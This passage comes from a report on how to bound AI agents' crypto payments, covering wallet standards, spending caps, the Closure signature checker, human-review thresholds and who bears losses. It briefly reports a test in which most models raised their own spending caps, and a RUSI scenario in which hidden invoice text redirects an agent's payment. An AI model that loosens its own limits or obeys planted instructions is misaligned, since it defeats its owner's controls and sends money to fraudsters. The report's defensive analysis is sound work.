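Templates in the agent's software protect Maria only while the agent has no other way to get a signature. Her wallet's code can enforce similar restrictions. She registers a separate key, often called a session key, for the agent and gives it its own limits, as in the streaming subscription described earlier.

Some restrictions work only in combination. Suppose the agent's key may call any function of the USDC contract as long as the first argument is Ben's address. This allows `transfer(Ben, 25000000)`, as intended, but it also allows `approve(Ben, 25000000)`, which lets whoever controls Ben's address send 25 USDC of Maria's money to anyone. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* therefore treats a recipient restriction as effective only if `transfer` is the sole function the key may call.

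Four Ethereum standards cover different parts of this arrangement.

| Standard | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ERC-4337 | Lets a wallet's own code decide which operations to accept | Final |
| EIP-7702 | Lets an ordinary key-controlled account run contract code | Final |
| ERC-7710 | Lets a delegate use a delegation to act from the owner's account | Draft |
| ERC-7715 | Lets an application ask a wallet for a permission | Draft |

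ERC-4337's shared contract has been live on Ethereum since March 2023, but the standard became final only this year. Its co-author Yoav Weiss changed the status in a commit without any announcement, according to Etherspot's *ERC-4337 reaches Final, Starknet private DeFi, Atomic cross-domain proofs, RLUSD goes multichain*. In the retrospective *ERC-4337*, Lee (2026), a developer who spent years building around the standard, finds little evidence that many users have moved from ordinary accounts to standalone smart-contract wallets.

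Under Ethereum's ERC-4337 specification, the wallet's `validateUserOp` function examines each operation and can return a start time and an end time for it. The function can apply any rule, including a check on which key signed and what the call contains. However, the shared contract validates every operation in a bundle before it executes any of them.

A limit that the wallet checks only during validation can fail. Suppose the agent may spend 60 USDC a day and submits two payments of 40 in one bundle. If the wallet updates its running total only when a payment executes, both payments see a total of zero during validation, and the agent spends 80. Participants in a discussion of *A map of the agent-mandate ERCs* (2026), a forum survey of Ethereum proposals, describe the same problem with revocation. An agent's operation that has passed validation can still execute after an earlier operation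 in the bundle freezes the agent's permission. The wallet avoids both problems if it repeats the check when it makes the call.

With EIP-7702, Maria signs an authorisation that points her existing account to contract code already on the blockchain, and the account can then apply that code's rules to her agent. The choice of code matters because the code can act for the whole account. According to Ethereum's description, the authorisation contains either the ID of one blockchain or a zero, which covers all of them, so a single careless signature could install a thief's code on several blockchains. Her original private key also keeps working, and the new rules don't restrict it or an agent that holds it.

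The two final standards, ERC-4337 and EIP-7702, can also create risks when used together. If an ERC-4337 operation from an account that uses EIP-7702 doesn't specify which code the account should be running, it could execute after someone has changed that code. Xia and colleagues cite a security analysis that found attacks that are possible only when the two standards are combined.

### Delegations and their caveats

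With ERC-7710, Maria doesn't have to register the agent's key in her wallet. Instead, her account signs a delegation that names the agent and lists restrictions, called caveats. When the agent wants to pay Ben, it sends the delegation and the proposed call to the delegation manager contract. In MetaMask's implementation, each caveat has its own small contract, an enforcer, which the manager calls before and after the payment. If any enforcer's check fails, the whole transaction reverts.

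Enforcers can restrict the target contract, the functions, the arguments, the amount per transfer period, the total amount, the number of calls and the time. A delegation permits everything its caveats don't rule out, so if Maria's software omits the amount caveat, the agent can send Ben her whole balance.

ERC-7710 specifies none of these caveats. According to the forum survey, the standard defines a single function for using a delegation, while caveats and revocation are features of MetaMask's software. A wallet could therefore follow the standard without enforcing any useful limits. The survey's author discloses developing a rival proposal, but the survey's description of ERC-7710 is easy to check against the standard.

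ERC-7715 covers the earlier step, in which an application requests a permission from Maria's wallet and the wallet shows her a prompt. On the enforcing side, most of these designs return only yes or no, so an agent whose payment fails can't tell whether its permission has expired, its budget has run out or it chose the wrong token, and it may try again. The plan for another draft, ERC-8226, is for the check to return a reason as well.

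Agents also pass work to other agents. *A map of the agent-mandate ERCs* found no standard among 271 Ethereum proposals that lets an agent create a second agent whose permissions are automatically no broader than its own.

### The worst loss under a cap

Limits are useful partly because they let an owner calculate the worst case. Suppose Maria keeps 5,000 USDC in her wallet. Her agent pays about 40 invoices a month, 36 of them for at most 30 USDC and four for between 100 and 600 USDC.

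A cap of 30 USDC per payment limits the loss from a single mistake to 30 USDC. It does almost nothing against someone who takes over the agent, because 167 payments would still empty the wallet. A daily cap of 60 USDC slows the thief, but the wallet will be empty on the 84th day if Maria never looks. Only an expiry or a total cap keeps part of the money permanently out of reach.

With a balance B, a daily cap d, n daily periods before the permission expires and a total cap K, the most that the agent can spend is

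min(B, n × d, K)

| Limits, each row adding to the last | Worst single payment | Worst total | What Maria gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 5,000 | Nothing |
| 30 USDC per payment | 30 | 5,000 | Four large invoices a month need her |
| 60 USDC per day | 30 | 5,000, over 84 days | A third 30 USDC invoice on one day has to wait |
| Expires after 7 days | 30 | 420 | She renews the permission every week |
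| 100 USDC in total | 30 | 100 | She renews after about four 25 USDC invoices |

The 420 USDC total depends on when the daily periods begin. If they start when the permission does, seven days contain seven periods. If they follow the calendar, a permission that runs from noon on Monday to noon the next Monday overlaps eight days, and the maximum rises to 480 USDC. A thief could then spend 60 USDC just before midnight and another 60 just after. You and colleagues count every period that overlaps the time window, and they warn that a prompt showing a daily amount understates the authority granted when the person meant to approve a single purchase.

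These totals are for one permission, so an agent with two keys that have the same limits can spend twice as much. Revoking a permission stops only the spending that comes after the revocation takes effect. Even if Maria can cancel a permission "at any time", whatever the agent can spend before she notices is still at risk.

Raising the cap to 600 USDC would let the agent handle the four large invoices, but the expected losses could outweigh the time saved. Suppose again that each correct payment saves Maria $1 worth of time and that every wrong payment reaches the cap. With an error rate of 0.1%, wrong payments would cost her an average of $24 a month under a 600 USDC cap (40 × 0.001 × 600), compared with $1.08 under a cap of 30. She would lose about $23 more to save an extra $4 worth of time. The higher cap pays for itself only if the agent's error rate is below about one in 5,700. This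 estimate is pessimistic because real mistakes usually fall short of the cap, but a few large payments often create most of the danger and less of the benefit than the many small ones.

Caps set in tokens have to be updated as token prices change. Lobstar Wilde intended a gift of $300, or about 35,000 LOBSTAR at its developer's valuation. A cap of 50,000 tokens would have stopped the transfer of 52.4 million. That cap was worth about $430 at the time, but it would have permitted a gift worth about $4,300 if the price had then risen tenfold. A cap in dollars adjusts automatically but needs a price from an oracle.

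### Keeping a limit out of the agent's reach

A limit protects Maria only if the agent can't change it. A limit is weakest when it's written in the prompt, because the agent may misread it or follow a planted instruction instead. Putting it in a settings file is better, but an agent that can edit files on the same computer may be able to change it there. In a 2026 test, most models raised their own spending cap when they were able to.

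As of November 2026, Coinbase's controls for agents run on the company's servers, so an agent on Maria's computer can't rewrite a limit directly. But if the agent also has the login that changes the settings, it can use that to raise the limit. Maria also has to trust the company, its staff and its security, because anyone who controls the server can change the limit.

A limit in the wallet's own code avoids that dependence but has a similar loophole. The wallet needs a function that lets Maria change the limits, and the agent can call it too if its permission covers calls to the wallet itself. The permission should exclude the wallet's own address and the contracts that store its rules, and changing the rules should require a key that the agent never holds.

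Server-side limits can also miss allowances. A server can refuse to sign a payment, but spending an existing allowance doesn't require its signature. If the server counts only the money leaving the wallet, it counts a signature that grants an allowance as zero. That signature passes the limit, even though it can let a stranger take the money later.

### x402 and AP2

Signatures of this kind matter more as agents begin to pay through shared protocols. In x402, an agent requests a web resource, such as a market report, and the server responds with HTTP status 402 and its payment requirements: the blockchain, token, amount, recipient and time limit. The agent returns a signed payment. A facilitator checks it, submits it to the blockchain and pays the gas, and the server delivers the report.

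Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) focuses on recording what the buyer approved. The buyer first approves an open mandate, which might allow a purchase of up to 25 dollars from certain merchants. A checkout mandate then fixes the contents of the cart, and the agent's key signs a closed payment mandate. AP2 can use x402 to make the payment.

An AP2 mandate specifies a merchant and an amount in cents, while the wallet signs a payment object that contains an address and an amount in base units. Someone has to translate the mandate into that object, and the translation can preserve every visible detail and still grant too much authority.

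### A 25 USDC permit that outlives its deadline

You et al. give the example of a person who asks an agent to buy a coffee subscription from a shop called Bean & Byte, for at most 25 dollars in USDC on Base, by Friday. The agent asks the wallet to sign a permit, which is a signature that creates an allowance without a separate transaction from the owner. The permit lists the shop's address as the spender, 25 USDC as the amount and Friday as the deadline, so everything on the screen matches the request.

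When someone submits the permit on Thursday, the token contract checks that the signature is valid and the deadline has not passed, then records an allowance of 25 USDC. The deadline limits only when someone may submit the permit, so the allowance does not expire.

If a thief steals the shop's key a month later and the shop hasn't used the allowance, the thief can call `transferFrom` and send the 25 USDC to any address. A simulation of the permit on Wednesday would have shown no balance changes. A simulation that also listed allowances would have shown the 25 USDC allowance, but not that it would last indefinitely.

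You and colleagues suggest that an honest wallet screen would read "anyone holding this can send up to 25 USDC to any address, forever".

The agent could instead have asked for a signature under ERC-3009, a draft standard that USDC also supports. Under ERC-3009, the owner signs a specific transfer, including its recipient, amount and time window. The contract checks the window when the money moves, and a one-time number prevents the signature from being used again. Both signatures include 25 USDC, the same shop and the same Friday, but the ERC-3009 signature allows only one payment, to the shop, before the deadline.

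### Authority closure and mandate refinement

You et al. define the authority closure of a signed object as every sequence of transfers out of the signer's account that anyone holding the object can cause. The definition covers anything the agent, the merchant and the facilitator could do, however unlikely, including working together and choosing when and how often to submit the object.

They write a mandate as

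M = (c, a, Y, κ, [t₀, t₁])

where c is the blockchain, a is the token, Y is the set of approved payees, κ is the most that may leave the account in total, and t₀ and t₁ are the start and end of the time window. The signed object refines the mandate if every sequence in its authority closure satisfies all of these terms. This is the same as saying that the authority gap described earlier is empty.

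The coffee permit fails because its closure includes a transfer of 25 USDC to a thief next month. That transfer violates the payee and time terms, although the permit displayed both correctly.

For a mandate with a fixed list of payees, a cap and an end date, You and colleagues prove that a signed object must meet three requirements. The signed fields, or contract code that the wallet trusts, must fix the recipient. The signed fields must also cap the total, and every transfer must execute within the mandate's time window.

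| Signed object | Fixes the recipient | Caps the total | Limits when money moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of 25 USDC | No | Yes | No |
| Permit for 25 USDC | No | Yes | No |
| ERC-3009 transfer of 25 USDC | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary signed transfer that the agent holds | Yes | Yes | No |
| Delegation for `transfer` only, with recipient, total and time caveats | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EIP-7702 authorisation for unknown code | No | No | No |

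An ordinary Ethereum transfer, such as Maria's payment to Ben, specifies the recipient and the amount but has no expiry date. If the agent keeps the signed transaction instead of sending it, anyone who obtains it can submit it months later, unless Maria has used its sequence number (nonce) for another transaction. A wallet that needs to enforce deadlines should therefore send mandate payments through a contract that checks the time.

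The strict definition is safer for an agent's payments because a stolen merchant key is one of the main dangers. Maria might not care where Bean & Byte sends the 25 USDC it is entitled to, and You et al. also test a relaxed version, in which a transfer counts as a payment to the shop if the shop chose the recipient. Permits fail this version too, because their allowance doesn't expire. Some objects from Permit2, a shared contract that uses later signatures to authorize token transfers, pass it because their allowances can expire.

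### A checker that calculates the worst case

You and colleagues built a program, Closure, that works out these limits before the wallet signs. For each object it calculates the possible recipients R, the maximum total A and the times [f, l] at which money could move. It accepts the object only if the blockchain and token match the mandate and

R ⊆ Y, A ≤ κ, and [f, l] ⊆ [t₀, t₁]

For the coffee permit, R is everyone, A is 25 USDC and l is infinite, so Closure blocks the wallet from signing and reports the recipient and the time as the reasons. The agent can then request an ERC-3009 signature instead.

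The meaning of a signature depends on the contract that uses it, so Closure keeps a registry of contracts whose code it knows. If an object relies on any other contract, Closure assumes that the recipient could be anyone. It likewise assumes that a delegation grants unlimited authority, then narrows that authority only for the caveats it recognises.

The Closure paper argues that an out-of-date registry can make Closure refuse good payments but can't make it accept bad ones. This is right about contracts missing from the registry, but it seems too optimistic about contracts already in it, because some, such as USDC, are upgradeable. If an administrator replaces a contract's code and the registry still describes the old version, the calculated limits may be wrong.

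### What the checks missed in 2,130 signed objects

To compare Closure with simpler checks, You and colleagues generated 2,130 signed objects, some correct and some with deliberate faults, such as a look-alike payee, an amount in the wrong units or a missing caveat. Each came with a mandate for $1 to $500. They then ran 62,979 short attack programs against the objects on local copies of the contracts. The programs tried submitting an object early or late, spending an allowance a month after the mandate ended, and using the same object repeatedly.

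For 1,680 of the objects, at least one program moved money in a way the mandate forbade. For the other 450, no program did.

| Check | Harmful objects accepted, of 1,680 |
|---|---|
| Simulate the intended payment | 840 |
| Simulate it and look for allowances | 630 |
| Compare the displayed fields | 570 |
| Compare the fields and the expiry | 295 |
| Apply an address policy | 646 |
| Pass both the field-and-expiry check and the address policy | 265 |
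| Closure | 0 |

Simulation missed half of the harmful objects because it runs only the expected payment. It accepted all 120 delegations with missing or badly chosen caveats, since using each one once, as intended, did no harm. This is a concern for x402, whose specification has facilitators verify ERC-7710 delegations entirely through simulation.

The address policy required every displayed address to belong to an approved payee or a known service, and it refused unlimited allowances. It wrongly refused 108 of the 450 harmless objects. Closure refused none.

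The 265 objects that passed both the field-and-expiry check and the address policy vary widely in how much harm they could do. Ninety, like the coffee permit, let someone send the money elsewhere, after the deadline, or both. One was a permit for 285.09 USDC, and an attack program used it to take the money 30 days after the mandate ended. Another 30 are pairs of signatures for a single payment, which an agent might produce if it thinks its first attempt failed and signs again. Both signatures work, so the buyer can pay twice. Of the rest, 90 merely become valid before the mandate starts, and 55 fall outside its limits by tiny margins, such as one second or a few base units. Matching the fields therefore isn't sufficient, but the count of 265 is a poor measure of how much money the gap puts at risk.

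The test also shows that the decimals error is as dangerous in a delegation or a maximum charge as in an allowance, because the other party can then take the whole balance.

### How far the result can be trusted

Closure's perfect score depends on several assumptions. The program must be given the true mandate, so someone must already have translated the merchant's name into the right address and the dollars into base units. The contracts in the registry must behave as their code specifies. The account must have no other outstanding permissions, except approvals for Permit2 and account code that the registry covers. The proof also assumes that an ordinary transfer sent by the wallet itself executes immediately, although real transactions can wait. Without that assumption, such transfers would fail any mandate with a deadline.

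The same researchers wrote the faulty objects, the attacks and the checker, so all three could share the same oversight. To test for this, they ran a separate tool that composed its own attack sequences against a sample of 71 objects. It found a forbidden transfer for 49 of the 56 harmful objects and for none of those that Closure had accepted. They also weakened Closure's rules one at a time, in 22 ways, and the tests detected every change except one that made no practical difference. These results are good evidence that Closure follows its own definition on these contracts. They don't show how often real agents or merchants produce faulty objects, because none of the 2,130 objects came from actual use.

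In a small trial with the standard x402 software, Closure allowed a 25 USDC purchase. It then refused a request for 25 USDC to a different payee and one for 26 USDC to the approved shop. The software's own limit was 40 USDC and the wallet still held 75 USDC, so neither the limit nor the balance would have stopped the second request.

### Who may submit the payment, and for which order

*Signed but Unbound*, by the same team, applies a stricter mandate. It requires one payment of an exact amount, for a particular order, submitted by a particular party. An ERC-3009 transfer passes Closure's test but fails this one because anyone who holds the signature can submit the transfer, and nothing in it identifies the order.

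You et al. tested 12 ways of authorising a payment against nine kinds of violation, using copies of deployed contract code and 300 random mandates for each combination. All 31,800 trials matched the authors' predictions. Within each combination, all 300 trials had the same outcome, so the authors sensibly describe the evidence as 106 separate checks rather than 31,800.

These gaps are less serious than the one in the coffee permit, because the money can still go only to the right merchant in the right amount. But a stranger who submits the payment first can make the facilitator's attempt fail, so the merchant sees an error for a request the buyer has paid for. Someone can also delay the payment until just before it expires. If two orders cost the same, a buyer may be able to present one payment for both.

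The conditions for these problems are common. Of 26,653 ERC-3009 payments in USDC that the team sampled on Base between May and November 2026, 98.7% took a route that any holder of the signature could have used. In 20-second samples, 40.1% of the payments matched another in payer, payee and amount, with an overlapping period of validity. A merchant can tell such payments apart by recording each one's one-time number, but not by checking only the payee and amount. The team didn't observe anyone exploiting this, and little is at stake in each payment. Half of the payments were for about half a cent or less, and half had less than five minutes left before they expired.

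Software can tie a payment to its order at no extra cost by making the payment's one-time number a hash of the order's terms. The merchant hashes the same terms and checks that the result matches. Restricting who may submit the payment is harder. If a facilitator submits it and the merchant has an ordinary account, the money must go through an additional contract that checks the facilitator and forwards the payment.

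MandateLock, the team's version of that contract, rejected all 10,800 payments whose terms the team had altered. It raises the cost of settling a payment from $0.00072 to $0.00090. That increase is trivial for a 25 USDC subscription, but for a typical payment in the sample, it raises the settlement cost from 13% to 16% of the payment.

The additional contract also makes the signature harder for a person to check. When the team tried it with MetaMask, the screen showed MandateLock's address as the recipient and didn't name the merchant. Changing the order altered only the one-time number, which looks random. The blockchain would enforce the exact terms of the purchase, but the buyer would have to rely on other software to learn them.

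## Human approval, recovery and who bears the loss

A payment can meet every coded limit and still be wrong. Maria can catch some of these payments if her wallet requires her approval before it signs. The wallet could require approval for every transaction, only for those above a set amount, or only for those involving a recipient or function it hasn't used before.

### When a review is worth the trouble

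Asking about everything removes much of the benefit of having an agent, as Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* points out. Suppose a review takes 50 cents' worth of Maria's time and catches a share d of wrong payments. If a payment of x dollars is wrong with probability p, and a wrong payment loses the whole amount, a review saves p × d × x on average. It is worth doing only if

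x > 0.50 / (p × d)

With an error rate of 0.1% and d at 80%, the threshold is $625. None of Maria's 40 monthly invoices is that large. Reviewing them all would cost her $20 a month and prevent less than $3 in losses.

The threshold is still useful because the wallet applies it to the amount in the call. If the agent mistakes cents for dollars, an invoice for 25 USDC becomes a call for 2,500 USDC, and the wallet prompts Maria for approval. She never owes anyone that much, so she would rarely have to review a correct payment.

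New recipients need a lower threshold because p is higher. If one in 50 first payments goes wrong, a review is worth its cost above about $31. An allowance moves no money when Maria signs it, so the wallet should ask her to confirm every allowance, whatever the amount. It should also keep a running total of payments, because the agent could otherwise avoid review by splitting one large payment into several small ones. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a guide to US law, similarly recommends pausing to confirm unusual merchants, atypical amounts and new payment methods.

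### What people understand when they sign

The 80% was an assumption. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Yuyang Qin and Haihan Duan, January 2026) gives some evidence about how well people review wallet requests.

Qin and Duan first surveyed 50 people, most of them experienced wallet users. To judge a request, 78% checked the token amount and 71% the recipient, but few looked at the expiry time or the blockchain. Respondents found function names hardest to understand. About 64% mainly trusted a familiar wallet or brand, and only 32% relied on contract data.

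The researchers then showed 30 people simulated MetaMask requests. Participants rated an unlimited allowance much riskier than an ordinary one (4.33 against 2.93 out of 5). Even so, 12 would have signed the unlimited allowance, and 13 would have signed the ordinary one.

In the main experiment, participants decided whether to sign each of six requests. One group saw a copy of MetaMask's screen, and the other saw the same screen with a panel that explained the request in plain language and labelled its risk.

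| Request | Risk | Signed, ordinary screen | Signed, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to a marketplace | Low | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Create an NFT | Low | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Vote on a proposal | Medium | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| Bridge or swap tokens | Medium | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Grant an unlimited allowance | High | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Phishing request | High | 32.7% | 17.7% |

The study reports overall accuracy of 67.9% with the ordinary screen and 84.2% with the explanation. On the four requests with a clear right answer, accuracy works out to 62.5% and 87.7%. Guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary screen was a poor basis for deciding. The study reports 64 people in each group, but its percentages fit groups of 52 and 51, so the results are somewhat less precise than they appear.

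People using the ordinary screen were about as confident on the two dangerous requests as on the harmless login, so a confident reviewer is not much safer than an unsure one. With or without the explanation, people took about 53 seconds per request.

Some of the improvement probably came from the risk labels, which participants mentioned most often. The study didn't test what happens when a label is wrong. One participant worried that a mistaken explanation would be worse than none, and an attacker would try to cause such mistakes.

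The participants had no money at stake and no reason of their own to make these transactions, which may be why so many refused a harmless login. Maria knows that she owes Ben 25 USDC, and the amount and recipient are what most people check. She would probably be better than the participants at spotting a cents error, but no better at spotting a dangerous permit.

With the ordinary screen, people refused about 65% of the dangerous requests and 40% of the low-risk ones. If each wrongly refused payment costs Maria the $1 it would have saved her, these refusal rates raise the threshold from $625 to about $1,380. With the explanation, the threshold is about $700.

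### Approval at an agent's pace

Two of the six requests in the experiment were dangerous, but someone reviewing an agent with a 0.1% error rate would see only one wrong payment in a thousand. Reviewing a thousand payments at 53 seconds each would take almost 15 hours.

Six requests are too few to test fatigue, but Qin and Duan cite earlier research in which people grew used to generic warnings and stopped reading them. A person who has approved hundreds of correct payments will probably catch fewer than 65% of the bad ones, so people may catch more if the wallet asks for approval less often.

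Waiting for a person to approve a swap also gives prices more time to move, so Maria should approve the minimum output and deadline as well as the quote on her screen.

### Delay, escrow, pause and freeze

Other arrangements give Maria a second chance after she or her agent has approved a payment.

| Remedy | What it can save | What it costs in speed | Who else gains power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay with a right to cancel | The whole payment | Every delayed payment waits | Nobody |
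| Escrow | The whole payment | The seller waits for the money | Whoever judges the delivery |
| Pause | Later payments only | Nothing until it triggers | Whoever can trigger it |
| Freeze | Tokens the recipient still holds | Nothing for most payments | The issuer or network operator |

Maria's smart-contract wallet could delay any payment above 600 USDC for 24 hours and let her cancel it with her own key. She wouldn't depend on any company, but she would have to notice the payment in time, so the alert must reach her through a channel the agent can't block. A day's delay is acceptable for a payment to Ben but usually not for a swap, because the price will have moved by then.

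In escrow, a contract holds the money until the seller delivers. If code can check the delivery, the buyer and seller don't need an intermediary. Otherwise, a person or an AI judge has to decide whether the seller delivered, and both sides have to trust that decision.

Coinbase's auto-stop is an example of a pause. The Paypers describes a user who sets a loss threshold of 5%. If the portfolio falls by more than that, the agent stops trading until the user turns trading back on in the app. The stop doesn't reverse the losses that triggered it. An ordinary fall in the market can also trigger it, and the agent then can't sell to limit further losses.

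A freeze depends on a token issuer, or someone else with special powers, acting before the thief swaps the tokens for something nobody can freeze. Coinbase runs the sequencer for Base, the service that puts the network's transactions in order. In Base's *Terms of Service*, it reserves the right to bar wallet addresses from using the sequencer, a power that could also lock out an innocent user.

### Is a human process a security feature?

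In *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) writes that smart contracts are a dumb idea because "a human process is actually a security feature". He then quotes research in which AI models attacked contracts in simulation. The models examined 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws, found two new flaws, and wrote attacks worth $3,694. A contract pays whoever exploits such a flaw, and no person reviews the payment first. A reviewer might also have questioned Lobstar Wilde's decision to give its entire token balance to someone who had asked for about $320.

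An advantage of automatic execution is that nobody can refuse or delay a valid payment, and it also makes very small payments practical. A human review that cost 50 cents would be about 100 times the typical half-cent payment in the sample studied by You and colleagues. Gong argues that agents can lower the cost of finding, buying and paying for small digital services, but that checking on them adds other costs, so agents are worthwhile only if the total cost falls.

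People also make mistakes when they approve transactions. Bybit's operator signed the transaction that cost the exchange about $1.5 billion, and in Qin and Duan's experiment, about a third of the people using the ordinary screen signed the phishing request.

Schneier's view is more convincing when applied to a bank's whole process than to an approval button. Bank staff can query a payment, recall it, investigate a complaint and refund a customer, mostly after the mistake has happened. Such a process makes sense for a $50,000 transfer that can wait until tomorrow, but a spending cap is enough for a half-cent payment.

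### What providers' terms say

If nobody can reverse a payment, the customer usually bears the loss under current terms. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reviewed the disclosures of five companies that let customers connect or run trading agents (Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull) and found that all five put the risk of investment decisions on the customer. Robinhood doesn't supervise or audit the agents that customers connect, though its support staff can compare an instruction with what the agent did. US brokerage insurance covers missing assets when a broker fails, but not trades the customer never wanted.

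Coinbase warns that agents may make mistakes or fail. According to The Paypers, users direct all agent activity and assume the risk of the transactions their agents execute. The trading limits reduce how much a customer can lose, but the customer still bears the loss. In its launch post, Coinbase compares its service to giving the agent a gift card instead of your bank account, which would limit the loss to the card's balance. But Coinbase also lets the agent use the customer's main account, which puts that account's whole balance at risk.

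Providers still have a reason to help customers catch errors. According to Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025), steps that prevent and correct mistakes can significantly reduce a provider's risk of liability.

Regulators have started to address agents directly. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that FINRA, which oversees US brokers, has told firms to watch for agents that act "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority".

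### Bank transfers and card payments

Bank customers aren't always better protected than smart contract users. According to Mondaq, US rules presume that a consumer authorised an electronic transfer from their account if they gave the agent the credentials, even if the agent exceeded what they intended. For business payments and wire transfers, the order generally binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure in good faith. In both cases, a valid instruction is treated as the customer's own, much as it is in a smart contract.

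Credit cards differ because the customer can dispute the purchase as well as the payment. Even if the agent had authority to pay, US law lets consumers dispute goods that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. The merchant usually bears the loss. The law is much less clear about disputes between the user and the agent's provider. In Mondaq's example, an agent books a flight that meets every stated requirement but leaves one hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck bags. The traveller could argue that a usable ticket was an unstated condition.

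Fortune (2026) reported in April that American Express plans to cover some of these mistakes itself. Under the terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the agent must be registered and must send the company a purchase intent that the customer has authenticated. If the purchase doesn't match that intent, the customer first tries to return the goods, and American Express then covers the full charge and other reasonable costs. It may refuse claims that depend on subjective words such as "best", so the protection is roughly limited to what a program could check. The cover would apply if Maria approved a 25-dollar coffee subscription and the agent bought one for 2,500 dollars, but probably not if she asked for the best coffee and disliked it.

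British refund rules leave a gap when a fraudster tricks an agent. In RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published in December 2026, Arzu Abbasova imagines a small business whose agent settles invoices below £1,000. Hidden text in an invoice causes the agent to use a fraudster's bank details. Banks must refund unauthorised payments, but the bank can argue that the business authorised this one when it set up the agent. A separate scheme refunds victims of scams that "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", but the rules don't specify whether deceiving the consumer's software counts.

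The Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, is planning a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that six banks complained in September 2026 that it is unclear who is liable and that dispute processes leave out relevant parties. One difficulty is that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the customer authorised.

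Both British refund routes rely on a bank or payment firm to pay the customer back. If Maria sends USDC from her own wallet, no such firm handles the payment.

### The guarantee gap

Making an agent more reliable reduces losses but doesn't compensate anyone for the losses that still occur. The researchers in Lichtenberg's report use the term "guarantee gap" for the difference between what safety techniques provide, which is a lower chance of failure, and the enforceable guarantee users want before they delegate something important.

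Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, propose to close the gap with the Agentic Risk Standard, which combines escrow with insurance. Their example is a service that converts 10 US dollars into Canadian dollars:

1. The user and the service sign an agreement that sets out the task, the deadline, a $2 fee and the test of success.
2. The user puts the fee in escrow.
3. The service needs the $10 before anyone can check the result, so an underwriter, in effect an insurer, assesses the risk. It quotes the user a premium of $0.20 and asks the service for $1 in collateral.
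4. If both agree, the service receives the $10. If either refuses, the job ends unless the user signs a statement accepting the full risk.
5. The service submits evidence, such as a bank receipt, and an evaluator compares it with the agreement.
6. If the job succeeded, the service gets the fee and its collateral back. If it failed, the user gets the fee back and can claim a covered loss from the underwriter, up to a limit.

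When an assistant agent acts for the user, either the user or the underwriter can give the second approval that releases the money. The underwriter can therefore replace the human reviewer for that step, though a person still has to accept the premium. Judging an agent's work is as difficult for the evaluator as for anyone else, and a vague agreement makes it harder.

In a simulation of the standard, Hua and colleagues set the premium at

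premium = p̂ × (M − D) × (1 + λ)

where p̂ is the estimated chance of failure, M is the money at risk, D is the collateral and λ is the underwriter's markup. For Maria's 600 USDC invoice, with an error rate of 0.1%, no collateral and a 20% markup, the premium is $0.72. This is only slightly more than the cost of a review, and it would cover the whole loss instead of catching some share of the errors. But an error rate that low is hard to verify, and an underwriter without good evidence would charge more. Hua and colleagues accept that pricing the risk is the main obstacle.

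In a simulation of 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%, users' losses fell by 61% when the underwriter charged break-even premiums. When it charged twice as much, fewer users bought cover and losses fell by only 24%. Both figures overstate the benefit because they leave out the premiums users paid.

The underwriter lost $1,412 at break-even premiums and made $3,419 with a 10% markup. The loss may have been bad luck, since break-even premiums give zero profit on average. An underwriter that misjudged the risk, expecting no failures and so charging nothing, lost $67,483.

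The simulation also assumes that failures are independent. If many agents fail together, the guarantee is worth only as much as the underwriter's reserves.
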